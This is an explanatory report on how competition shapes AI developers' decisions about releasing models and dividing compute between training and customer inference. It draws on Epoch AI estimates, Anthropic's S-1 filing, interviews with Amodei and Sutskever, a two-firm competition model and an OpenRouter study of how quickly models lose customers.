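# Release now or train the next model: how competition shapes AI developers' release and compute decisions

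## What AI developers use their computing capacity for

Companies that build large AI models use the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Both jobs need specialized processors, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and rival designs from Google and Amazon. The industry calls computing capacity "compute" and measures it in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars.

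Compute is scarce. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI facilities in 2026 and still could not meet full demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A chip can't serve customers and train the next model at the same time, so every developer has to divide its capacity between the two. Each time it finishes a model, it also has to decide whether to sell it, sell a cheaper model instead, offer it to a few customers, or keep it for internal use. Competition affects both decisions. A developer may lose customers to a rival's release if it holds a model back, but if it uses most of its chips to serve customers, a rival may have trained a better model a year later.

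The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX).

### Claims on a developer's chips

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Each request adds to the cost, so the total grows with the number of customers and the length of the jobs they submit.

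Training a model begins with pretraining on large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Those attempts are a form of inference, so training a model and running one overlap more in the work the chips do than in how developers' accounts categorize it.

Research compute, which most company accounts call R&D compute, is all the computing capacity that does not serve customers. It includes the final training run, which produces the version that the developer releases, and the long and expensive work that precedes it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes that earlier work: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and whole models that the company trains and never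 releases.

Experiments take so much compute because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers can only find out by running it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, doubling the research staff alone speeds progress by about 46%, doubling research compute alone speeds it by about 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula illustrates why a developer with excellent researchers still wants more chips for them.

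AI developers also use compute to run models for their own staff. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures are based on the prices that outside customers would pay, so the cost to OpenAI is probably lower. This usage has recently doubled roughly every month, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI.

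Developers also use computing capacity for safety research and for monitoring, in which automated systems check what models are doing. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026 while it paused part of its training. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, and that AI-led research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories could overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research.

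### Why capacity is fixed in the short run

Developers order capacity long before they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, mostly on contracts that last for years. Anthropic's contracts run from one to 20 years, and some start only between 2028 and 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). After Nvidia sells a chip, someone still has to install it in a building with enough power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use.

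Developers with enough money still have to wait for computing capacity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Supply is tighter, and the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) in May. Developers can occasionally rent a finished data center, as Anthropic agreed to do from xAI that spring. But their usual suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI products. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

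Anthropic owes its suppliers billions of dollars for compute, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If customers leave, a developer still pays the same rent on the idle chips, so it has good reason to use them for research.

A developer can move chips between research jobs within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on a model class named Astra to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that over the next week, the GPUs allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra had held about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by about 2%.

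That episode involved reinforcement learning on both sides of the move. Shifting chips between customers and research meets more obstacles:

- Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and the developer may have no power to turn those chips over to research. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's capacity for running OpenAI models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. For Anthropic, sales through partners took roughly 10% of its compute in 2025.
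- Chips differ. Anthropic uses four families of them, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable one, according to Forlini.
- A large final run needs a great many chips together for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Capacity that customers leave free overnight cannot substitute for that, though it can run small experiments.

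### What a developer can do with a finished model

A full release makes a model available to anyone who wants it. The developer usually runs the model on chips it controls and charges for access, so a popular release brings in both revenue and high inference costs. If the developer publishes an open-weight model instead, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Much of the inference then happens on other people's chips, and other companies can collect much of the revenue.

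A developer can also release a smaller or cheaper version. OpenAI sold GPT-4o mini alongside GPT-4o in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini took 10^24 to 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, compared with 1 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. A smaller model generally needs fewer operations for each answer, so the same chips can serve more customers. Developers often make such models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model that the company may keep for internal use.

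Under a restricted release, only selected customers or partners can use the model. This caps demand on the developer's chips and lets the developer choose who has access. Under internal deployment, only the developer's staff use the model, to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successors. The model earns no direct revenue but still occupies chips. The last option is to neither release the model nor use it regularly, in which case the training compute yields only what the researchers learned from the run.

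A model can pass through several of these stages. The developer may first use it internally, then share it with a few partners, and release it to the public months later. A developer may hold a model at an early stage because it lacks the chips to serve everyone, because the model is worth more as a private tool than as a product, or because wide access would be dangerous. These situations look much the same from outside, and looking at budgets is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

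### Known budgets

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the 2024 research cost at $2 billion and the total for training and research at $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the final-quarter figures are projections, and the inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

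Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The resulting estimate ranges from about $130 million with every input at its low end to about $1.2 billion with every input at its high end. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into chip-hours. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or 9.6% of research compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research work. Denain and Wu later found that final runs were also a minority of research compute at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so experiments account for a smaller share of the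 operations performed than of the money spent.

Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic in 2025 on figures from The Information, a technology news site, which reported $4.1 billion for training models, $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means that delivering the product cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats all of this as inference spending, which is an overestimate if the figure includes other delivery costs. It calls these estimates "somewhat speculative".

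Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned stock market listing, gives newer figures. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, while revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute money went to research, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

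| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Customers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of $16.3 billion | about half | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | under a third | Downing |

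At OpenAI, inference compute grew more than fourfold in a year while research compute grew by roughly 60%, so the share of the compute budget spent on serving customers rose from a quarter to half. At Anthropic, that share fell even as revenue multiplied. Each dollar Anthropic spent on inference brought in about $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and more than $5 in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase may reflect differences in accounting, since a press report of a gross margin and a company's own estimate in a prospectus may not count the same costs. If most of the increase is real, Anthropic could serve far more business with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for research. Whether commercial success takes chips away from the next model therefore depends on how much customers pay for each hour of chip time.

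### Who uses the chips

Dollars are an imperfect measure of capacity, because developers pay different prices for different hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates quantities of chips instead. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. The estimates below are for December 2025 and cover research and inference together.

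| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI has the firmest basis. The company disclosed that the electrical power of its computing fleet was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided the power added each year among the chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million, close to the first result.

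The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that it rents cheaper chips. Epoch AI has to guess how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity reaches their AI laboratories, because both companies also use their large stocks of chips for advertising and recommendation systems, and Google rents many to outsiders.

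The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes, and concluded that the five probably had less than half. A developer short of chips therefore bids against many other users as well as its direct rivals. The leaders have been outbidding those other users. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025.

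None of the five developers regularly publishes how it divides its computing capacity among customers, staff use, experiments, final training runs and monitoring. OpenAI has not explained how its figures distinguish "training" from "research". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest. It proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow and gives a snapshot from inside the company. The snapshot covers a single week in July, so it doesn't show how the division changes when a final run starts or a popular product launches. When a developer says it held a model back for lack of capacity, outsiders have no chip-by-chip record to check the claim against.

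## How much to spend on training and how much on serving customers

OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on serving customers in 2025, while Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget that way in the first half of 2026. These shares depend on two decisions. The first is a technical decision about how to reach a given model quality at the lowest total cost, since a developer can spend more on training a model and less on running it, or the reverse. The second is a commercial decision about how good a model to aim for, when customers supply much of the money for training and rivals keep improving their own models.

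### Training more to run a model for less

The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A smaller model therefore costs less per answer, and a developer can make up for its size by training it on more data (overtraining). A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by removing the parameters that matter least and training the rest again (pruning). Alternatively, developers can spend less on training and more on each answer. They can run a weaker model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer (repeated sampling), or have it write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought).

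In 2023, Epoch AI estimated how far developers can trade training compute against inference compute. As a rule of thumb, a single technique reduced one by about a factor of ten and increased the other by somewhat more than that. Techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other, so Epoch AI estimated that combining techniques could reduce either kind of compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

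Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* turns such an exchange rate into a rule for dividing a compute budget. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute at the same quality. Total compute is then lowest when α/(α + β) of it goes to training and β/(α + β) to inference.

The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for all the answers it will give. If the developer moves a small distance x along the exchange, towards more training, the total becomes

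T × 10^(βx) + I × 10^(−αx).

If T and I already give the lowest total, a small move in either direction cannot reduce it, so the total's slope at x = 0 must be zero. That slope is ln(10) × (βT − αI), so βT = αI, and training's share, T/(T + I), is α/(α + β). At this minimum, a slight increase in training equals the reduction in inference it allows.

When α and β are both 1, the rule splits compute evenly between training and inference. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 arithmetic operations) for training and 100 for inference. It could deliver the same quality with 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101 by using ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference.

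If α = 1 and β = 0.5, about 3.2 times as much training cuts inference tenfold, and the rule puts 1/1.5, or two thirds, of compute into training. Take a developer with 300 zettaFLOP, split evenly between training and inference. If it raises training by 26% (0.1 orders of magnitude), it can cut inference by 37% (0.2 orders of magnitude). Its total falls to about 283, with two thirds going to training. A developer that starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference can't reduce its total this way. The same step would raise it to about 315, and the opposite step to about 317.

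The table below applies the rule to the exchange rates that Epoch AI reported in 2023, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Training share under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a language model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning, at the largest scale tested | 0.7 | 1 | 59% |
| Search in a board game, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Search in a board game, strong play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 41% |
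| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These shares are approximate, because each measured rate is an average over a wide range, while the rule applies to the rate at the developer's current position. But all of them lie between about one third and two thirds. Spending on training and inference would differ by more than a factor of ten only if the ratio of α to β were above 10 or below 0.1, and none of the measured ratios is close to either.

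Epoch AI also compared the rule with a rough estimate for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), or about 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models of that period on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. Training one model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to a year of OpenAI's output.

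The measurements predate reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI listed chain of thought among its techniques but gave no exchange rate for it. Reasoning models use more inference for each answer, and their training consists largely of generating answers, so the 2023 rates may not apply to them. The formula works with any rate. If one order of magnitude more reinforcement learning reduced inference by two orders of magnitude, the formula would assign two thirds of the budget to training. If it reduced inference by only half an order of magnitude, training would get one third.

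### Experiments, uncertain demand and rivals

Epoch AI names several limitations of its rule. The rule assumes that a developer knows in advance how much customers will use the model. It leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data, which may limit inference more than training. It also ignores falling chip prices, which make compute for next year's inference cheaper than compute for today's training. Finally, developers eventually run out of ways to reduce inference costs by spending more on training. If a developer has already applied every known method and demand keeps growing, inference can take up most of the budget.

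The formula also leaves out experiments, which is a larger omission. T is the compute that goes into a particular model, but most research compute goes to other things. By Epoch AI's estimates, training took 22% of OpenAI's combined training and inference compute in 2024 if only final runs count as training, and 74% if all research compute counts. Both figures fall outside the range in the table. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is weak evidence that the company was following the rule, because most of the research half probably went to experiments. An experiment's results can improve every later model, so their value depends little on how many answers the current model will give.

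The rule also holds quality fixed, although rivals compete largely on quality. Even so, under the rule, a developer expecting to lose its customers soon has less reason to invest in making a model cheap to run. Suppose α and β are both 1, and a developer expects a rival's release to halve the number of answers its next model will ever give. Its cheapest plan is then to spend 29% less on training that model and accept a 41% higher cost per answer. The rule can't settle the commercial question of whether the developer should also aim for a better model, and so keep its customers longer.

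### Amodei's case for stopping near the middle

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this question in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His argument starts from the premise that model performance rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute yields about the same gain. He said that Anthropic sees this pattern in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. An extra billion dollars therefore buys a developer that already spends $50 billion on training about a tenth of the improvement it would buy one that spends $5 billion.

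Amodei illustrated this with a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and splits it equally between inference and training, which he also called research. The $50 billion for inference supports $150 billion of revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. Patel asked why such a company would not put more than half into training and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that going to 70% would make the training budget only 1.4 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is about 15% of the increase from $5 billion to $50 billion. It would also cut inference spending by $20 billion. At $3 of revenue for each dollar of inference, revenue would drop to $90 billion and the profit would become a loss of $10 billion.

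Amodei argued that a company that put everything into training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. If it put everything into inference, it would fall behind and lose its customers. He concluded that training takes a substantial fraction of the budget, "Not 5%, not 95%", and offered 50% as a stylized figure, not as Anthropic's target.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put more than two thirds of its compute spending into research and earned more than $5 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference. At $5 per dollar, the company in Amodei's example could spend $70 billion of its $100 billion compute budget on research, earn $150 billion from the $30 billion it spends on inference, and make a profit of $50 billion. High margins on inference therefore allow a larger research share than the one in his example.

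### Ordering capacity before the customers arrive

In Amodei's account, a developer has only loose control over the split. It orders compute a year or two ahead and has a target for dividing it, but customer demand determines how much is left for research. Suppose, extending his example, that the developer spends $100 billion on compute. If customers want only $30 billion of inference, revenue is $90 billion, $70 billion of compute is left for research and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $70 billion, revenue is $210 billion, the company makes $110 billion and only $30 billion of compute is left for research. A large profit can thus mean that the developer ordered too little compute, while a developer that loses money can still have plenty of compute for its next model.

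Ordering too much compute is more dangerous for Anthropic than ordering too little. At the start of 2026, its annualized revenue was about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous years. If that pace held, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare for that growth, Anthropic would have had to order $1 trillion of compute a year, which Amodei put at $5 trillion over five years. He said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered too little compute, it would lose some customers and be able to do less research, but it would survive.

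Patel thought this caution was hard to square with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a system. If established companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the developer could put them to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel answered. Amodei granted that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

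He also disputed that the industry was buying too little computing capacity. He roughly estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, that this amount would about triple each year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That would bring spending to several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. He said Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the largest developers were buying. It sold mainly to businesses, whose demand he considered steadier than consumers', and its margins gave it a buffer.

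Their disagreement depends mostly on how soon revenue would follow a breakthrough. Amodei was far more confident about the technology than about its adoption, and thought trillions in revenue might arrive anywhere from one to five years after the breakthrough. A lender will not wait five years, and using the chips internally, as Patel suggested, would help only if the research produced something the company could sell or persuaded investors to keep funding it.

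Amodei's warning of certain bankruptcy holds only if a developer could not rent out its surplus chips. In 2026 it could have done so, since the price of a GPU-hour was rising. But if the whole industry had overestimated demand, every developer would have tried to rent out chips at once and the price would have fallen. By October, Forlini reported, Anthropic was planning to spend $567 billion on compute, about a ninth of the commitment Amodei had called ruinous.

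Anthropic was also short of capacity for its customers during 2026, while most of its compute went to research. Demand alone cannot explain that split. The company must have kept some compute on research despite unmet customer demand, either by choice or because the chips were hard to reassign.

### Two firms that train against each other

Patel's remark about the competitor points to a gap in the argument from logarithmic returns. A small improvement may be worth little in itself but a great deal if it makes a model better than the rival's. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this affects the split between training and serving customers.

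Two firms each own one unit of compute. The first spends a share s of it on training and serves customers with the rest, and the second spends a share t on training. Customers pay more for inference from the better-trained model, so the first firm earns

(1 − s) × 2s/(s + t).

The same formula gives the second firm's earnings, with s and t exchanged. If both firms train equally, the fraction equals 1 and each firm earns 1 − s. Their training then cancels out, and both would earn more if both trained less.

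For any given t, the first firm earns most when s² + 2st = t. The second firm faces the same condition with s and t swapped. The only positive solution to both is s = t = 1/3, so each firm spends a third of its compute on training and earns 0.67. They could instead agree to spend only a tenth each.

| | First firm trains | Second firm trains | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
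| Both keep the agreement | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The first firm breaks it | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| The second firm responds | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Neither can gain by moving | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both firms earn more under the agreement than they do by competing, but each can earn even more by breaking it while the other keeps to it. That extra gain disappears once the other responds. If both firms valued future earnings and could see each other's training, the threat of that response might keep them to the agreement. Real developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so a firm that kept to the agreement might not notice that its rival had broken it until the rival released a better model.

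The training share rises with the number of firms. With n equal firms competing in the same way, each spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its compute on training, which is 40% for three firms and 44% for five. The share never reaches one half, because a firm that trains more has less compute left to earn money from its better model. Competition in this example therefore produces a split near the one Amodei described, without using a logarithm.

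The example assumes that customers have a fixed amount to spend, so better models only move money between firms. In practice, a better model can do work that no earlier model could, and customers then spend more in total. Suppose that both firms' earnings also grow with the square root of their combined training. Competing firms would then each spend 43% on training, while 33% would maximize their combined earnings. Agreeing on 33% would raise their earnings by only 3%, and agreeing on 10% would leave each firm earning 24% less than under competition. If earnings instead grew in proportion to combined training, firms would spend half on training whether they competed or cooperated.

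How much rivalry distorts the split therefore depends on whether a better model's revenue comes from new spending or from rivals' customers. The market's recent growth suggests that much of it has been new spending. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $100 million at the end of 2023, $1 billion a year later and $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's inference compute also grew more than fourfold between 2024 and 2025. Two companies can't both grow like that by taking customers from each other. Once growth slows, the fixed market becomes the better description, and developers face more pressure to train merely to keep up.

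The example also assumes that the firms are equally large and that training brings in revenue immediately. A developer actually trains now and earns later, and can borrow in the meantime. Amodei described a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run. That model makes $2 billion, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next one. Patel objected that nobody can separate the model's profit from the spending on its successor, because a company that stopped training would keep its margins for perhaps two months. Investors have to cover the loss for as long as training budgets keep growing this fast.

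### Safe Superintelligence, a company with no customers

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried putting everything into research. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. The company planned to have one goal and one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to ignore its rivals' release schedules. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI called this approach "scale in peace" and then published no research for two years. In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

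In the two-firm example, SSI would have s = 1 and would get the best training its budget allows but earn nothing. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so Amodei's argument that a company in this position could not raise money is too strong, at least for a company with a famous founder. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors have so far funded research at companies without revenue on a much smaller scale than customers and investors together have funded it at the leading developers.

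Patel asked Sutskever about this gap in November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion. Sutskever said it was smaller than it looked because larger companies had obligations that SSI did not. They spend much of what they raise on inference, he said, and because they have products, they also need engineers and salespeople and have to devote part of their research to product features. They split the rest of their research among many projects and types of model.

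Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Epoch AI's estimates support him, putting OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 at about $8 billion, excluding inference. Excluding inference does narrow the gap in 2025, from more than five times SSI's total funding to a little under three times. But this comparison understates the gap, because it sets one year of OpenAI's spending against all the money SSI had ever raised, some of which had to pay for staff. Sutskever did not dispute the figure and returned to the point about divided research, saying that what matters is what a company does with its compute.

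Sutskever's better argument is that testing a new idea takes relatively little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current era of AI, ran on two GPUs. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs from 2017 for any experiment, which he equated with about two current ones. He conceded that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when every company uses the same methods. But he said a company trying something different needs only enough compute to show that it works.

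Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard because people tested it at larger and larger scales. A lab with 50 promising ideas needs compute to find out which will keep working as models grow. Sutskever agreed about the transformer's history but maintained that SSI had enough compute for its purposes. On July 27, 2026, SSI announced a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This fits both views, since SSI had apparently found something worth testing with modest resources, as Sutskever had predicted, and then needed far more compute to take it further.

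The deal also tied SSI more closely to Nvidia as a supplier. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and will now use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia said it invested after getting a rare look at SSI's closely guarded research. SSI has no customers, but it still had to convince its investors and its chip supplier in private.

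Patel also objected to keeping a model in-house until it is finished, arguing that aircraft and Linux became safer because people used them, found faults and corrected them. Sutskever largely agreed. He said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the system he had in mind would learn many of its skills on the job after release. He had also come to think it more important to show powerful AI to the public early, because people find it hard to imagine from descriptions. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, but said the plan could change if superintelligence turned out to be far off or if the public would benefit from seeing the technology sooner.

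SSI may already have changed its plan. In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI intended to release its first model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, wrote that he had received access to the most important model release of the year, but he didn't name the developer. 机器之心 linked his post to SSI, and Globes also reported that the company could be about to present a model, but neither had confirmation. At the time of the Nvidia deal in July, SSI had no product and no revenue. If it released a model publicly and ran it on its own chips, it would have to set some of them aside for customers.

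## How quickly a released model loses its customers to rivals

A developer dividing compute between training a model and running it has to guess how many answers the model will give before customers move to a better one. Where switching is easy, most customers move within months. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed the weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. From these results, they estimated how much a version must sell to repay its training and how often to expect releases from competing developers.

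### Sales on OpenRouter

The sales took place on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every major developer's models through a single connection. Its customers are mostly companies and programmers who build AI into their software. They can change models by editing a short piece of text, and they pay the model developer's posted price plus a small fee. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

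Zhang and colleagues treat each version as a separate product whose trained parameters never change. An old version answers as well as it did at launch, so if it loses customers, they have probably found something better. The team calculated revenue from token use and posted prices, and estimated capability from tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. They call a version "frontier" if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of the versions then available.

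The median frontier version lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. These periods start from each version's fourth week, when early customers had had time to adopt it. GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of revenue after its launch in May 2024 and had less than 1% a year later.

The study measures these declines in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. A fall of 0.69 log points leaves half of the starting value. Unlike percentages, log points add up over time, so two successive falls of 0.69 equal a fall of 1.38 and leave a quarter. A frontier version loses about 3.2 log points of share a year, which leaves it with 4% of its starting share.

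A version's revenue in dollars fell much less, because OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew faster than the leading developers. If its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the same version would have earned 67% to 78% less.

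Developers seldom cut prices to keep these customers. They changed the price of a closed model in fewer than 5% of the months it was on sale. The price of a given level of capability still fell by 71% a year, because new versions offered more capability at the same price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar turnover in its own OpenRouter data. The ten most-used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February 2025.

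### Who takes the lost share

A version can lose customers to rivals or to its own developer's next model. Rivals release too often to separate these two causes by comparing sales before and after a rival's release. Zhang and colleagues tracked the leading versions of four developers, and each version faced 48 to 74 comparable or better rival releases during that time. Across all versions, the average loss was 0.26 log points in the four weeks after a comparable rival release and 0.24 in the rare four-week periods without one.

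They therefore worked out which products gained the share that each version lost. Their reference group was versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. They assumed that these versions stayed as attractive to buyers as before, so a fall in the group's combined share meant that the alternatives as a whole had become more attractive. They then divided each version's loss among the products that had gained, assuming that a new product takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one.

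For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer rival versions accounted for 84% of the loss of customers and the developer's own newer versions for 14%. Price changes explained almost none of it. But customers may move more readily to the same developer's next model than to a rival's. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure for the developer's own versions rose to 36%, and the figure for rivals was 79%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the older versions also appeared to become more attractive in this calculation, which offset part of the loss.

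The estimate of about four fifths for rivals depends on the reference group. It stays between 76% and 90% when the group's minimum age is set from 12 to 45 weeks, but falls to 53% at 52 weeks. The estimate also has a large statistical uncertainty because it uses only 28 versions, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 63%.

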